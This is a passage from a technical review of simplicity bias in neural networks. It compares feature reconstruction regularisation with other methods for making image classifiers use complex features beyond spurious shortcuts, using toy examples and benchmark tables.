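On DomainBed, retraining the head with FRR helped least on the two datasets with the fewest classes, VLCS and PACS, as expected if having too few logits limits the method. However, the gain was by far the largest on TerraIncognita, which has only ten classes, so the number of logits can't be the main influence there.

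### Neural collapse

People often keep training a network after it classifies every training example correctly, to bring the loss closer to zero. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured how the learned features change during this phase, using three types of convolutional network and seven image datasets. They called the pattern they found neural collapse. The features of each training image moved towards the average for its class, until images of the same class had almost identical features. The class averages also became equally spaced, and the head's weights for each class lined up with that class's average.

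FRR cannot help once the features have collapsed completely. Colour and shape may still vary in the images, but the learned features no longer reflect this, so s is effectively zero. With ten classes, the decoder has only ten different feature lists to rebuild, and ten logits are enough for that. If we measure features from their overall average, a decoder made from a rescaled copy of the standard head's weights rebuilds every collapsed list exactly, so the penalty can be zero without any change to the head.

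Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) connect collapse with spurious features in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*. They trained a network for 500 epochs on a version of CIFAR-10 in which a misleading attribute usually indicated the class. For about the first 60 epochs, accuracy rose quickly on the images that followed this pattern, and the features learned for them began to collapse. The network then fitted the exceptions, mostly by memorising them. Its loss on them reached zero, but its accuracy on similar test images stayed low. The exceptions also prevented the collapse from completing.

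Wang and colleagues argue that without the exceptions, the features would have collapsed completely around the shortcut. If so, the risk to FRR is greatest when the simple feature predicts every training label, as it does for the white swans and black bears.

Collapse often seems to be incomplete in practice. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) expected collapse to explain why retraining the head helps. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, they report no strong evidence of it on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments or MultiNLI, either within the usual training time or after more than three times as long. Within-class variation was similar on training and held-out data.

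However, these results may understate collapse in the features the head receives. For ResNet-50, Hill and colleagues measured 100,352 numbers per image, which matches 2,048 features at each of 49 positions. The head normally receives only each feature's average over those positions, and averaging could remove some of the variation.

FRR's results also suggest that some variation in the features remains after long training. Addepalli and colleagues trained their ten-class network for 500 epochs, while Papyan and colleagues trained theirs for 350 on similar datasets. The reconstruction penalty still improved accuracy from photographs alone, which it could not have done if the features had collapsed completely.

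If collapse becomes a problem, held-out images might help. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that collapse often occurs on training data but not on test data, where the learned features still vary within each class. FRR retrains its head on the same data as the backbone, where collapse is strongest. But its penalty doesn't use labels, so it could be computed on unlabelled held-out images while the cross-entropy loss still used the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues also got better results when they retrained the head on held-out images, although their data was balanced and labelled.

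Held-out images can't restore a feature that the backbone has discarded. Hui and colleagues found cases in which more collapse on the training data went with learned features that worked less well on another task.

### Degenerate features and the frozen head

Addepalli and colleagues freeze the head and the decoder during fine-tuning so that the backbone can't easily turn all its features into copies of colour. The earlier example with two features and one score showed that copying is still possible, and the same is true with any number of logits. If the decoder's weights φ are the least-squares choice for the frozen head, then for any list of logits z, the feature list φz produces exactly those logits, and the decoder rebuilds φz exactly. A backbone could therefore compute suitable logits z from colour alone, output φz as its features, and classify every training image correctly with zero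 reconstruction penalty.

Freezing the head gave better results on ten-class MNIST-CIFAR, but that experiment couldn't test for this kind of copying. The photograph backbone never received the digits, so it couldn't replace photograph features with copies of digit features. A single backbone that received the whole image would be a harder test.

### Irrelevant features

Colour and shape both predict the label in the toy data, but a real backbone may also encode features that don't. The reconstruction penalty doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explored how robust FRR is when the learned features include severely irrelevant ones.

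Suppose we add an irrelevant feature u to the toy problem and set the noise variance back to 1/12. Here u is the direction the animal is facing, +1 or −1 at random. If the head ignores u, the decoder can't recover it, and the mean squared error on u is 1. Equal weights on x₁, x₂ and u reduce this to 0.81 but raise the error on x₁ and x₂ from 0.04 to 0.24. Among all heads that classify every training example correctly, these weights minimize the largest error on any one feature. A larger weight on u would reduce the error on u further, but the head would start to misclassify training examples.

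The extra weight lowers accuracy if x₁ loses its link to the label. A head with equal weights on x₁ and x₂ alone still gets every example right, but the head that also uses u gets only 75% right, because when the animal faces the wrong way, u cancels the contribution from x₂ and leaves only noise.

This is the worst case, where the choice between heads that fit the training data depends only on the penalty. Real training stops earlier, and the cross-entropy loss would normally keep the weight on u lower. Hill and colleagues found that even after ten times the usual number of steps, retrained heads hadn't reached the maximum-margin solution, their theoretical limit. But the example also shows a drawback of rescaling the learned features to the same spread. Rescaling protects a weak but useful feature from a strong one, but it also makes the penalty for ignoring a tiny irrelevant feature as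 large as for any other.

Balestriero and LeCun found a similar conflict in ordinary images. They used principal components to split photographs from TinyImagenet into parts, then trained and tested classifiers on each part. Classifiers reached 45% accuracy on the part that accounted for 90% of the variation in the pixels, and 55% on a part made of the weakest components, which accounted for only 20%. The details that matter most for reconstructing a photograph were less useful for recognising what was in it. Autoencoders also learned the useful details last.

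FRR is partly protected against this because it rebuilds learned features instead of pixels, and training on labels has already removed some irrelevant variation from those features. Neural collapse removes more, but it removes variation within a class whether it comes from the direction the animal is facing or from the neglected shape, so it can't be relied on to leave FRR only the useful variation.

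Keeping the classification loss also helps. When Balestriero and LeCun added a classifier to an autoencoder, its encoding became much better for recognising objects, and its reconstructions stayed just as accurate. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet could range from 50% to almost 90%. Adding a classifier works if the encoding is large enough to hold both the details that dominate the image and those that identify the object. For images without backgrounds, an encoding with a fifth as many numbers as the image was enough to bring the goals of reconstruction and classification close to alignment. For TinyImagenet, the conflict between them disappeared only when the encoding was as large as the image.

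FRR's encoding is far narrower, with ten logits for 1,024 learned features in the ten-class experiment. Balestriero and LeCun's proportions don't carry over directly, because the learned features are less varied than raw pixels, but a narrow output still leaves little room for irrelevant variation alongside the useful kind. Even so, FRR's largest benchmark gain came on camera-trap photographs, which contain plenty of scenery, so irrelevant variation evidently didn't prevent an improvement there. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training.

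## Other methods for making networks use complex features

FRR does little for a feature that the backbone never learned. Other methods intervene earlier in the network, train several classifiers at once, or change the loss or the order of training. They also differ in how much prior knowledge they require about which features are reliable.

### Erasing simple features in the early layers

Simple features tend to be available in a network's first few layers, and the later layers pass them on. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, use this to find simple features without being given a list of them. They attach a small auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer. If the classifier can predict the label, that layer already contains a predictive feature, probably a simple one such as colour.

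Training alternates between two steps:

1. The main network and the auxiliary classifier both learn to predict the label with cross-entropy. The auxiliary classifier's gradient doesn't reach the main network, so it has to work with the features that are already there and can't reinforce them.
2. After a few dozen batches, the auxiliary classifier stays frozen for one step while the layers below it change to minimise a "forgetting loss".

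If the auxiliary classifier gives the n classes probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the forgetting loss is

L_f = −(1/n) Σ log p_c,

where the sum runs over the classes. This is lowest when every class has probability 1/n, so that the classifier is only guessing. With two classes, the loss is 1.97 if the classifier is 98% sure of "swan" and 0.69 if it is undecided. The lower layers can reduce the loss by removing colour. They can also reduce it by encoding colour in a form that this particular frozen classifier can't read, which is a good reason to alternate the steps, because the classifier can then find colour again in the next round.

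The position and depth of the auxiliary classifier determine how complex the erased features can be. Tiwari and Shenoy attach it after the first, second or third of a ResNet-18's four stages. They use validation accuracy to choose the classifier's position and depth, and the strength and frequency of the forgetting steps.

The sieve had mixed results on data with known features. On coloured 0s and 1s, where colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings using validation images with random colours. The network then classified 99.5% of randomly coloured test digits correctly, compared with 57.0% after standard training. On MNIST-CIFAR, the same procedure gave an accuracy of only 62.4% (standard deviation 4.6 points) with the digits shuffled, compared with 58.1% for standard training.

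The sieve did stop the network from using the digits, since accuracy fell to chance when the vehicles were shuffled instead. But the network learned little about the vehicles, although Shah and colleagues had trained a different network to 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone. Erasing a simple feature creates an incentive to learn the complex one, but doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it.

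The main test on photographs uses Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), in which a network has to identify one of six human activities. In the training images, the background always fits the activity, for example rocks for climbing. The test images show the same activities against other backgrounds, such as ice. Tiwari and Shenoy started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and chose the sieve's settings in two ways:

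| Source of the validation images | Standard training | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the test set | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| 20% of the training set | 35.3% | 65.8% |

The second row is the more impressive result. Validation images from the training set contain no unusual backgrounds, so they can't show which settings make a network ignore the background, yet the sieve still gained 30 points. The 16.5-point difference between the two scores for standard training shows how much the choice of validation images can matter. (The two baselines may also differ in other ways, because methods tested on BAR often add a few images with unusual backgrounds to the training data.)

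Tiwari and Shenoy report only one choice of validation set for ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that people selected because classifiers trained on ImageNet get them wrong. They trained the network on nine broad classes from ImageNet and took the validation images from the same source. The network scored 40.0% on ImageNet-A, compared with 24.9% for standard training and 36.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

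Tiwari and Shenoy stress that they don't use labels for the spurious feature. They don't use them in training, but on CelebA they chose the settings by averaging validation accuracy over groups defined by hair colour and gender, which requires gender labels for the validation images. They also argue that tuning should make the sieve at least as good as standard training, because the search can include a setting with no forgetting. Even if it does, the sieve could still be less accurate than standard training on shifted data when the validation images resemble the training set.

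### Training many classifiers and choosing one

If colour and shape both predict every training label, the data don't show which one the label is supposed to describe. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that a regulariser alone can't solve this problem. Someone has to supply more information, and they propose doing so after training. Their method trains a collection of classifiers that rely on different features, then selects one.

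The classifiers can share a backbone. Each has its own small network g_i in place of the usual head, and a penalty makes these networks respond to different changes in the learned features h. For any two of them, the penalty is the dot product

∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h),

where ∇g_i(h) lists how much classifier i's highest score changes when each learned feature changes slightly. Training minimises the sum of the classification losses plus λ times this penalty, added up over all pairs of classifiers and all training examples.

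The gradient of a linear head is its list of weights. Two heads with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) on colour and shape have a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. Heads with weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) have a penalty of zero, and all four heads give a white swan a score of 4. The penalty therefore encourages one head to specialise in colour and another in shape, without reducing training accuracy.

However, the penalty as written can fall below zero. The heads (5, −1) and (−1, 5) also score white swans at 4, and their penalty is −10, although each counts one feature as evidence for the wrong class. A large λ could therefore produce classifiers that are different but useless, which is another reason to select carefully.

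Teney and colleagues extended MNIST-CIFAR to images with four blocks, one each from MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each block predicts the label. They tested every network on four sets of images, each with only one informative block. They trained 32 ordinary networks with each of several popular regularisers and repeated this five times. Every network used only the MNIST digit and scored no better than chance on the other three blocks. With the diversity penalty, some networks in the collection learned patterns that the ordinary ones ignored.

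Choosing a classifier from the collection requires either images in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label, or an expert who can inspect which features each classifier uses. Teney and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever classifier in each collection did best on the test data. This is the accuracy of a perfect choice, and a real user would often do worse.

In the comparison by Tiwari and Shenoy, the diverse classifiers scored 67.1% on BAR with validation images from the test set and 64.4% with validation images from the training set. The sieve beat the second score by 1.4 points, less than its standard deviation of 1.8. The comparison somewhat favors the diverse classifiers, because they used a ResNet-50 and the sieve used a smaller ResNet-18.

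Vasudeva and others (2023) use two models instead of a large collection. They first train a simple model, then train the main network with a penalty on the dependence between its predictions and the simple model's. If both models are accurate, their predictions will be related because both match the label, so the penalty measures only the dependence that remains once the label is known (the conditional mutual information). For example, if both models are more confident about whiter swans, the penalty is positive, and the main network can reduce it by relying less on colour.

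This method needs no labels for the spurious feature, but someone has to decide how simple the first model should be. If the first model can recognise shape, the penalty will discourage the second from using shape as well. Like FRR, the method fails if colour doesn't vary within a class, because the penalty is then zero even if both models rely on colour alone.

### Several hypotheses at test time

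A more recent method also uses diversity, but applies it after deployment. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using unlabelled images from the new setting, usually by reducing the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the network is confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* that reducing entropy doesn't determine a unique solution. They ran an existing method, DeYO, on blurred photographs with five random seeds. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

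Their method keeps several copies of the normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network, and freezes everything else. Each copy adapts with its own optimiser settings while a penalty keeps the copies different, and the method then averages their predictions. One version of the penalty discourages the copies from having similar input gradients, as in Teney and colleagues' work, which shares two of its authors. (The printed formula has the wrong sign, so minimising it would make the gradients more alike, contrary to the paper's description.)

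The main benchmark is ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of noise, blur and other damage to ImageNet photographs. These are average accuracies for a vision transformer that receives one image at a time:

| Adaptation method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| DeYO, one copy | 60.6% |
| Several copies, no diversity penalty | 62.2% |
| Several copies, gradient penalty | 63.1% |

Most of the improvement over DeYO comes from averaging several copies, and the penalty adds about one point. With a ResNet-50 and a changing mix of classes, the penalty added 1.5 points to a plain ensemble, but over 60% of that gain came from foggy images, where accuracy rose from 1.4% to 15.8%.

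Shamsi and colleagues argue that adapting a single model can amplify simplicity bias. The ImageNet-C results are only indirect evidence for this, because blur and fog don't separate simple features from complex ones. The method also can't supply a feature that the frozen layers don't compute.

### Changing the loss

Puli and others (2023) attribute networks' reliance on shortcuts to cross-entropy's preference for large margins. They point out that networks use a shortcut that fails to predict some training labels even when the reliable feature predicts them all, so the shortcut adds no information.

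Seeking a large margin can favour the worse feature. Suppose, for example, that shape is always +1 for a swan and −1 for a bear, while colour is +3 or −3. Colour matches the label in every training image except one, a black swan. That image has some peculiarity of size 3, such as an odd patch of pixels, that lets the classifier memorise it. A classifier that uses shape alone gets every image right, and it needs a weight vector of length 1 to give each a score of at least 1.

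The maximum-margin classifier does this with a shorter vector. If there are so many ordinary images that memorising them individually has a negligible effect, its weights are about 0.21 on colour, 0.36 on shape and 0.43 on the peculiarity, which gives a vector of length 0.60. A white swan scores 3 × 0.21 + 0.36, or about 1. The black swan in the training set also scores 1, because the peculiarity adds enough to compensate for its colour. But a new black swan without the peculiarity scores −0.29, so the classifier classifies it as a bear.

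Puli and others instead propose favoring uniform margins, meaning equal scores for all examples of a class. In the example, the classifier that uses shape alone gives white and black swans the same score whether or not they were in the training set, while the maximum-margin classifier does so only for the swans it trained on. For a simple linear task, they prove that favoring uniform margins leads to a classifier that depends only on the perfectly reliable feature. Their losses discourage very high scores, much as spectral decoupling does. Puli and others report that this reduced reliance on shortcuts in image and language tasks.

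The method changes only the loss and doesn't need labels for the shortcut during training. But it works only if the shortcut is less reliable than the core feature in the training data. If every training swan is white and every bear is black, a classifier that uses only colour also has uniform margins, so favouring uniform margins doesn't push it towards using shape.

### Training the head before the backbone

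Many networks start from a backbone pretrained on a much larger dataset, so the first priority may be to preserve complex features they already have. Kumar and others (2022) showed that ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all layers at once, can damage such features.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear network, where the backbone is a matrix A and the head's score is w·(Ax). For each training example, the gradient for A is proportional to the prediction error times wxᵀ, so A changes only in directions that the training inputs contain. The head w changes at the same time and becomes fitted to the altered features, so it can give wrong scores when new data contains the unaltered ones. If the head is already good when fine-tuning begins, the errors are small and the features change less. Kumar and others therefore recommend training the head first and then the whole network, as FRR does.

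*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* tests whether this also protects against simplicity bias. The experiment pairs each class of CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The backbone is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The test images pair digits and photographs at random, and the photographs come from STL-10, a different collection, so a network that uses only the digit should get about 10%. These are the accuracies, averaged over three runs:

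| Training method | 95% match | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, from random weights | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| All layers, from the pretrained backbone | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Head only | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Head first, then all layers | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

With a perfect match, the pretrained network lost most of its ability to classify by the photograph when all its layers were trained at once. Training the head first prevented most of this loss. With a 95% match, further fine-tuning gave better results than training the head alone, perhaps because training on the exceptions improved the backbone's photograph features. With a 99% or 100% match, further fine-tuning made the network slightly worse.

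A head trained on a pretrained backbone did well here even with a perfect match. This seems to conflict with Addepalli and colleagues' ten-class experiment on similar data, where retraining the head with cross-entropy hardly helped. The results probably differ because this ResNet-50 had learned its features from ImageNet photographs and had never learned to rely on digits, while their backbones had trained on the paired data for 500 epochs.

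The advantage of training the head first also depends on how much the backbone has to change. When a model with CLIP features was trained on DomainNet sketches and tested on other styles of image, full fine-tuning reached 45.2% accuracy, while training the head first reached 79.9%. On CIFAR-10, where good performance required larger changes to the backbone, full fine-tuning did slightly better, averaging 87.5% on two shifted test sets compared with 86.8% for training the head first.

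The paper then tests three ways of making head training harder. One perturbs the learned features in the direction that changes the prediction most and penalises that change. Another perturbs them to make the head as uncertain as possible. The third trains several sparse heads and averages their weights. On the paired images, each method raised accuracy with random digits by at least two points over ordinary head-first training. On CIFAR-10, they raised average accuracy on the shifted test sets from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%. On the sketches and a third dataset, they changed accuracy by at most one point in either direction. All of these protocols need a good pretrained backbone but no group labels.

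### Preserving information throughout the network

FRR requires only that the logits preserve the learned features. A stronger requirement would be that every layer preserves its input, so that information about shape can't be discarded before it reaches the head. The invertible networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* meet this requirement by construction, but they still need an extra loss term to make their logits depend on this information.

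Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self Identity Mapping*, use a softer constraint that works with ordinary architectures. A network such as a ResNet consists of a series of blocks. If block l turns z_{l−1} into z_l, an auxiliary decoder G_l tries to rebuild z_{l−1} from z_l. The penalty adds up the errors over all L blocks:

L_SIM = Σ MSE(z_{l−1}, G_l(z_l)), for l = 1 to L,

where MSE is the mean squared error. When computing the gradient, the method treats the target z_{l−1} as fixed. This removes the direct incentive to make the features easier to rebuild by simplifying the target, which is a danger when FRR fine-tunes the backbone.

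Rebuilding everything would take a lot of computation, and strict invertibility would limit what the network can compute. Cai and colleagues therefore tested a version that rebuilds only a compressed form of the features at a random 20% of the positions in each block's output. Too strong a constraint reduced accuracy. Gains on ordinary image classification were mostly a few tenths of a point.

Cai and colleagues also tested it on two of the DomainBed datasets used for FRR. The table sets their results beside those of Addepalli and colleagues, which have a separate baseline:

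| Dataset | Standard training, then with Self Identity Mapping | Standard training, then with both FRR stages |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.4% → 87.6% | 85.5% → 87.5% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.9% → 48.0% | 46.1% → 54.1% |

The gains on PACS were almost the same. FRR gained far more on TerraIncognita, although some of that may come from its extra training steps.

Self Identity Mapping encourages the backbone to retain shape information but, unlike FRR, does not address a head that gives shape too little weight. In principle, a network could be trained with both penalties.

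Like FRR, Self Identity Mapping can preserve irrelevant features as well as useful ones, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction may favour some features over others. The problem is probably less severe than in FRR, since a block's output has far more dimensions than ten logits.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
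| Feature sieve (Tiwari and Shenoy) | Early layers, by erasing features that already predict the label | Validation data, preferably shifted | A complex feature that the network still fails to learn after the simple one has gone |
| Diverse classifiers (Teney and colleagues) | The number of classifiers and how much their gradients overlap | Shifted data or expert inspection to choose one | The lack of information about which feature is reliable |
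| Penalty on dependence on a simple model (Vasudeva and others) | What the main network shares with the simple model | A suitable choice of simple model | Reliance on a simple feature that doesn't vary within a class |
| Multi-hypothesis adaptation (Shamsi and colleagues) | Normalisation layers, after deployment | Unlabelled images from the new setting | Features that the frozen layers don't compute |
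| Uniform margins (Puli and others) | The classification loss | A core feature more reliable than the shortcut in training | A shortcut that predicts every training label |
| Head-first fine-tuning (Kumar and others) | The order of training | A backbone pretrained on varied data | Features missing from the pretrained backbone |
| Invertible networks with an extra loss | The architecture and the loss | A second classifier during training | A preference for the wrong one of two features that both predict the label |
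| Self Identity Mapping (Cai and colleagues) | Every block of the backbone | Auxiliary decoders during training | A head that gives complex features too little weight |
| FRR (Addepalli and colleagues) | The head, then the backbone | Learned features that vary independently within a class | Features that the backbone never learned |

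## When a preference for simple features helps

All of these remedies assume that the neglected feature is worth using, but the training data can't confirm this when colour and shape both predict every training label. One of the earlier toy heads favours colour and the other shape, so they disagree about a polar bear. The head that favours shape is right if the labels name the species, while the head that favours colour is right if the labels record coat colour.

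Teney and three co-authors demonstrated this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. They trained small fully connected networks on ten classes of images, each combining an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, where both parts predicted the label. In one test set only the digit was informative, and in the other only the photograph. Networks with ordinary ReLU units relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. They then replaced the ReLU with an activation function tuned on validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Networks trained with this function on the same training images relied more on the photograph. An activation function tuned for the digit shifted them toward the digit instead.

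The missing information came from the validation images, but the change was only partial. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous ones, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit.

### Learning as compression

When the simple feature is less than perfectly predictive, the training data do contain some evidence about which feature to use, and the amount of data matters. Marty and colleagues work out how much by treating a network as a compressor. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they can already see. You first send a model p, then whatever corrections its predictions need. Leaving out the randomness that no model could predict, the expected cost in bits is

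cost(p, N) = L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. A complex model therefore becomes the cheaper choice once N exceeds

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

Suppose that colour matches the label 75% of the time and shape always does. A model that uses only colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that uses shape leaves none. Suppose also that the colour model takes 100 bits to describe and the shape model takes 1,000 (both numbers are invented). With 500 images, the total is 100 + 406 = 506 bits for colour and 1,000 for shape, so the colour model is preferred. With 2,000 images, the total for colour is about 1,720 bits and the total for shape is still 1,000, so the shape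 model is preferred. The preference switches at about 1,110 images, or at about 1,920 if colour matches the label 90% of the time. If colour always matched the label, both models would have D = 0 and the preference would never switch, however many images of white swans and black bears we collected.

To estimate L(p), Marty and colleagues train a network on a small sample, measure its loss on the next batch of examples, add that batch to the sample and start again. The description length is the sum, over all batches, of the loss above its final level. A simple feature is therefore one that a network can learn from few examples. This makes the theory nearly circular, but they measure each feature separately, with the others shuffled, and then predict which one a network will use when all are available.

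The experiments tested the predictions on coloured handwritten digits. The label indicated whether the digit was at least 5, and the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. In the first scenario, colour indicated the correct label 75% of the time, and the digit always did. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on many relied on the digit, so more data made the networks more robust.

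The second scenario reversed this. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit could give at most 85% accuracy. Colour matched the final label perfectly, but red meant "5 or more" in one half of the data and "less than 5" in the other. A watermark along the edge of each image, drawn from 50 random patterns for each half, showed which half the image came from. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could interpret the colour correctly and predict the labels more accurately than the digit allowed. The networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they switched to the watermark. That rule fails on new images with unfamiliar watermarks, so collecting less data would have been better here.

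Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to the digit earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from the digit later when watermark patterns were added, as the formula implies. (The caption of one figure reverses the second effect.) Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump because it compares models that each use one kind of feature. The tests cover only small networks and simple images, because estimating description lengths requires training many networks.

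The formula may help explain why networks ignored 49 perfect features in the noisy linear experiment by Shah and colleagues. The linear feature was uninformative for only one example in ten, so using it alone took only 0.1 extra bits per label. A more complex rule that removes those 0.1 bits needs ten examples to make up for each extra bit in its description. Gradient starvation may also have led the networks to rely on the linear feature.

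Marty and colleagues add that pretraining should lower the description length of complex features, because the network has already learned part of them from other data. This fits the finding that a head trained on a pretrained backbone classified by the photograph even when the digit predicted the label perfectly.

### Evidence that simpler generalises better

A stronger claim is that the simplest rule that fits the training data is usually right, even for new kinds of data. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an image generator trained on pictures of circles. The circles were large or small, red or blue, and on a light or dark background. The training pictures covered only four of the eight combinations, but the generator drew the other four correctly on request.

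To study why, Ge and colleagues trained a small network on an easier version of the task, copying three numbers from input to output. The training inputs clustered around four corners of the unit cube: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The network also copied inputs near the other four corners, which it had never seen. They then trained more than a hundred other networks that copied the training inputs too but gave altered outputs near the unseen corners. These networks had larger weights, which they take as a sign of greater complexity.

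The comparison is somewhat biased against the altered networks, because they had to fit 400 extra examples, most of them with arbitrary outputs. The task also didn't include a simple feature that would mislead the network later.

Their theory assumes that many parameter settings β fit the original data equally well and that the true one, β*, is the simplest of them according to some measure R, such as the sum of squared weights. The learner minimises

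average training loss + λR(β).

If every wrong setting that fits the data is more complex than β* by at least a fixed gap Δ, the learner's excess loss on the new kind of data shrinks like (log n)/n, where n is the number of training examples. Part of the bound on this loss grows like 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that part. Without a fixed gap, the loss shrinks slightly more slowly if settings almost as simple as β* are also very close to it.

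The guarantee is only as good as the assumption that the truth is simplest. The learner never sees the new data, so it heads for the simplest rule that fits the old data whether or not that rule is true. With white swans and black bears, it would converge on colour just as quickly if the labels named the species. (The proof also doesn't cover modern networks directly, since it requires more examples than parameters.)

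The practical evidence is broader. Zhang and colleagues turn simplicity into a penalty that works during ordinary training. They blend one training image gradually into another, record how the network's output changes along the way, and fit a polynomial to the result:

P(α) = c₀T₀ + c₁T₁ + … + c_K T_K.

Here α goes from 0 to 1 as the blend proceeds, and T_k is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k. The "effective degree" is the sum of k × |c_k|. A straight-line output with c₁ = 0.5 has an effective degree of 0.5, while a wiggly output with only c₃ = 0.5 has an effective degree of 1.5. Training adds the average effective degree over many pairs of images to the usual loss, and takes up to about twice as long as a result.

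| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small transformer | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, original training recipe | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet, stronger recipe | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (ViT-B/32), average of five shifted test sets | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (ViT-B/16), average of five shifted test sets | 53.7% | 55.3% |

The CLIP results matter most here because they show that a stronger preference for simplicity can go together with better performance on new kinds of images. Both models were fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the penalty raised their accuracy on all five shifted sets, which include sketches, artistic renderings and objects in odd positions. The penalty also helped game-playing agents on levels they hadn't seen. Gains on three language tasks were within a point and no larger than the variation between runs.

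Zhang and colleagues looked for a case where their penalty would fail and chose MNIST-CIFAR. With the digits randomised, the small transformer scored 47.95% with the penalty and 48.05% without it. The test couldn't have shown harm, because the ordinary network was already at chance. Images where the digit matches the label 95% of the time would be more informative, because an ordinary network would then rely partly on the vehicle, and the penalty could reduce that reliance.

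A smaller example comes from particle physics. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained a transformer to tell the sprays of particles produced by gluons from those produced by W bosons. A penalty encouraged the model to give the same output when the particles were viewed from a differently moving frame of reference, and it led to simpler solutions by two measures. Accuracy on the original task was about the same with the penalty (94.0%) as without it (94.2%). When Z bosons replaced W bosons, accuracy was 78.4% with the penalty and 76.6% without it, a difference roughly the size of the variation between runs. The penalty encodes a known symmetry of physics, so it also supplies outside information that a general preference for simplicity lacks.

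### Matching the bias to the task

The main purpose of the learned activation functions was to find the right amount of simplicity from data, since simplicity may help on some tasks and hurt on others. Each function is a curve made of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trains a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to lower the loss on validation data. The finished curve then replaces the ReLU in new networks, which train as usual.

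Learning the activation function improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, on ordinary image classification tasks (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers). A search that started from the ReLU ended at a function close to the GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Teney and his co-authors suggest that researchers had found a nearly optimal bias for these tasks by trial and error.

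Results changed when the network had to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7. The images were the same, but the function was harder because neighbouring numbers can belong to pictures with nothing in common. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1% on house numbers, from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10, and by one to three points on the other two datasets. The networks that did better were also more complex.

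Learned activations also helped on tabular data, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Over 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and on some a simple network was already close to the best. On modular arithmetic, networks with learned activations reached high test accuracy about ten times faster.

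A bias tuned for one task can reduce accuracy on another. For example, the activation function learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6% in the single-number version of the task.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* reports a similar dependence in larger models. The researchers fine-tuned versions of CLIP on CIFAR-10 and smoothed their activation functions, which made the models less sensitive to fine detail. Strong smoothing raised the ResNet-50 version's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, from 90.2% to 92.3%, but lowered its accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 41.2% to 26.6%. On camera-trap photographs, milder smoothing gave the best average for both ResNets, while a transformer did best with a slightly weaker simplicity bias than it started with. The transformer's out-of-distribution results were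 erratic, improving by almost the same amount whether the researchers weakened or strengthened the bias.

Most of this work supports a preference for functions that are simple as a whole, and such functions need not rely on the simplest feature. Once the backbone has computed colour and shape, a head that adds them is just as linear as one that uses colour alone. A network could therefore be smooth and still use several features.

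### Hedging with FRR

FRR has no information about which feature is reliable, so it pushes the head to spread weight over everything the backbone has learned. The earlier toy data, with five copies of x₁ (standing for the simple feature) and one of x₂, show what this buys and what it costs. The table compares the maximum-margin head, which favours x₁ by 5 to 1, with the equal weights that FRR prefers:

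| Change in the new data | Maximum-margin head | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ becomes pure noise | 70% | 100% |
| x₂ becomes pure noise | 100% | 100% |
| x₁ points to the wrong class | 0% | 50% |
| x₂ points to the wrong class | 100% | 50% |

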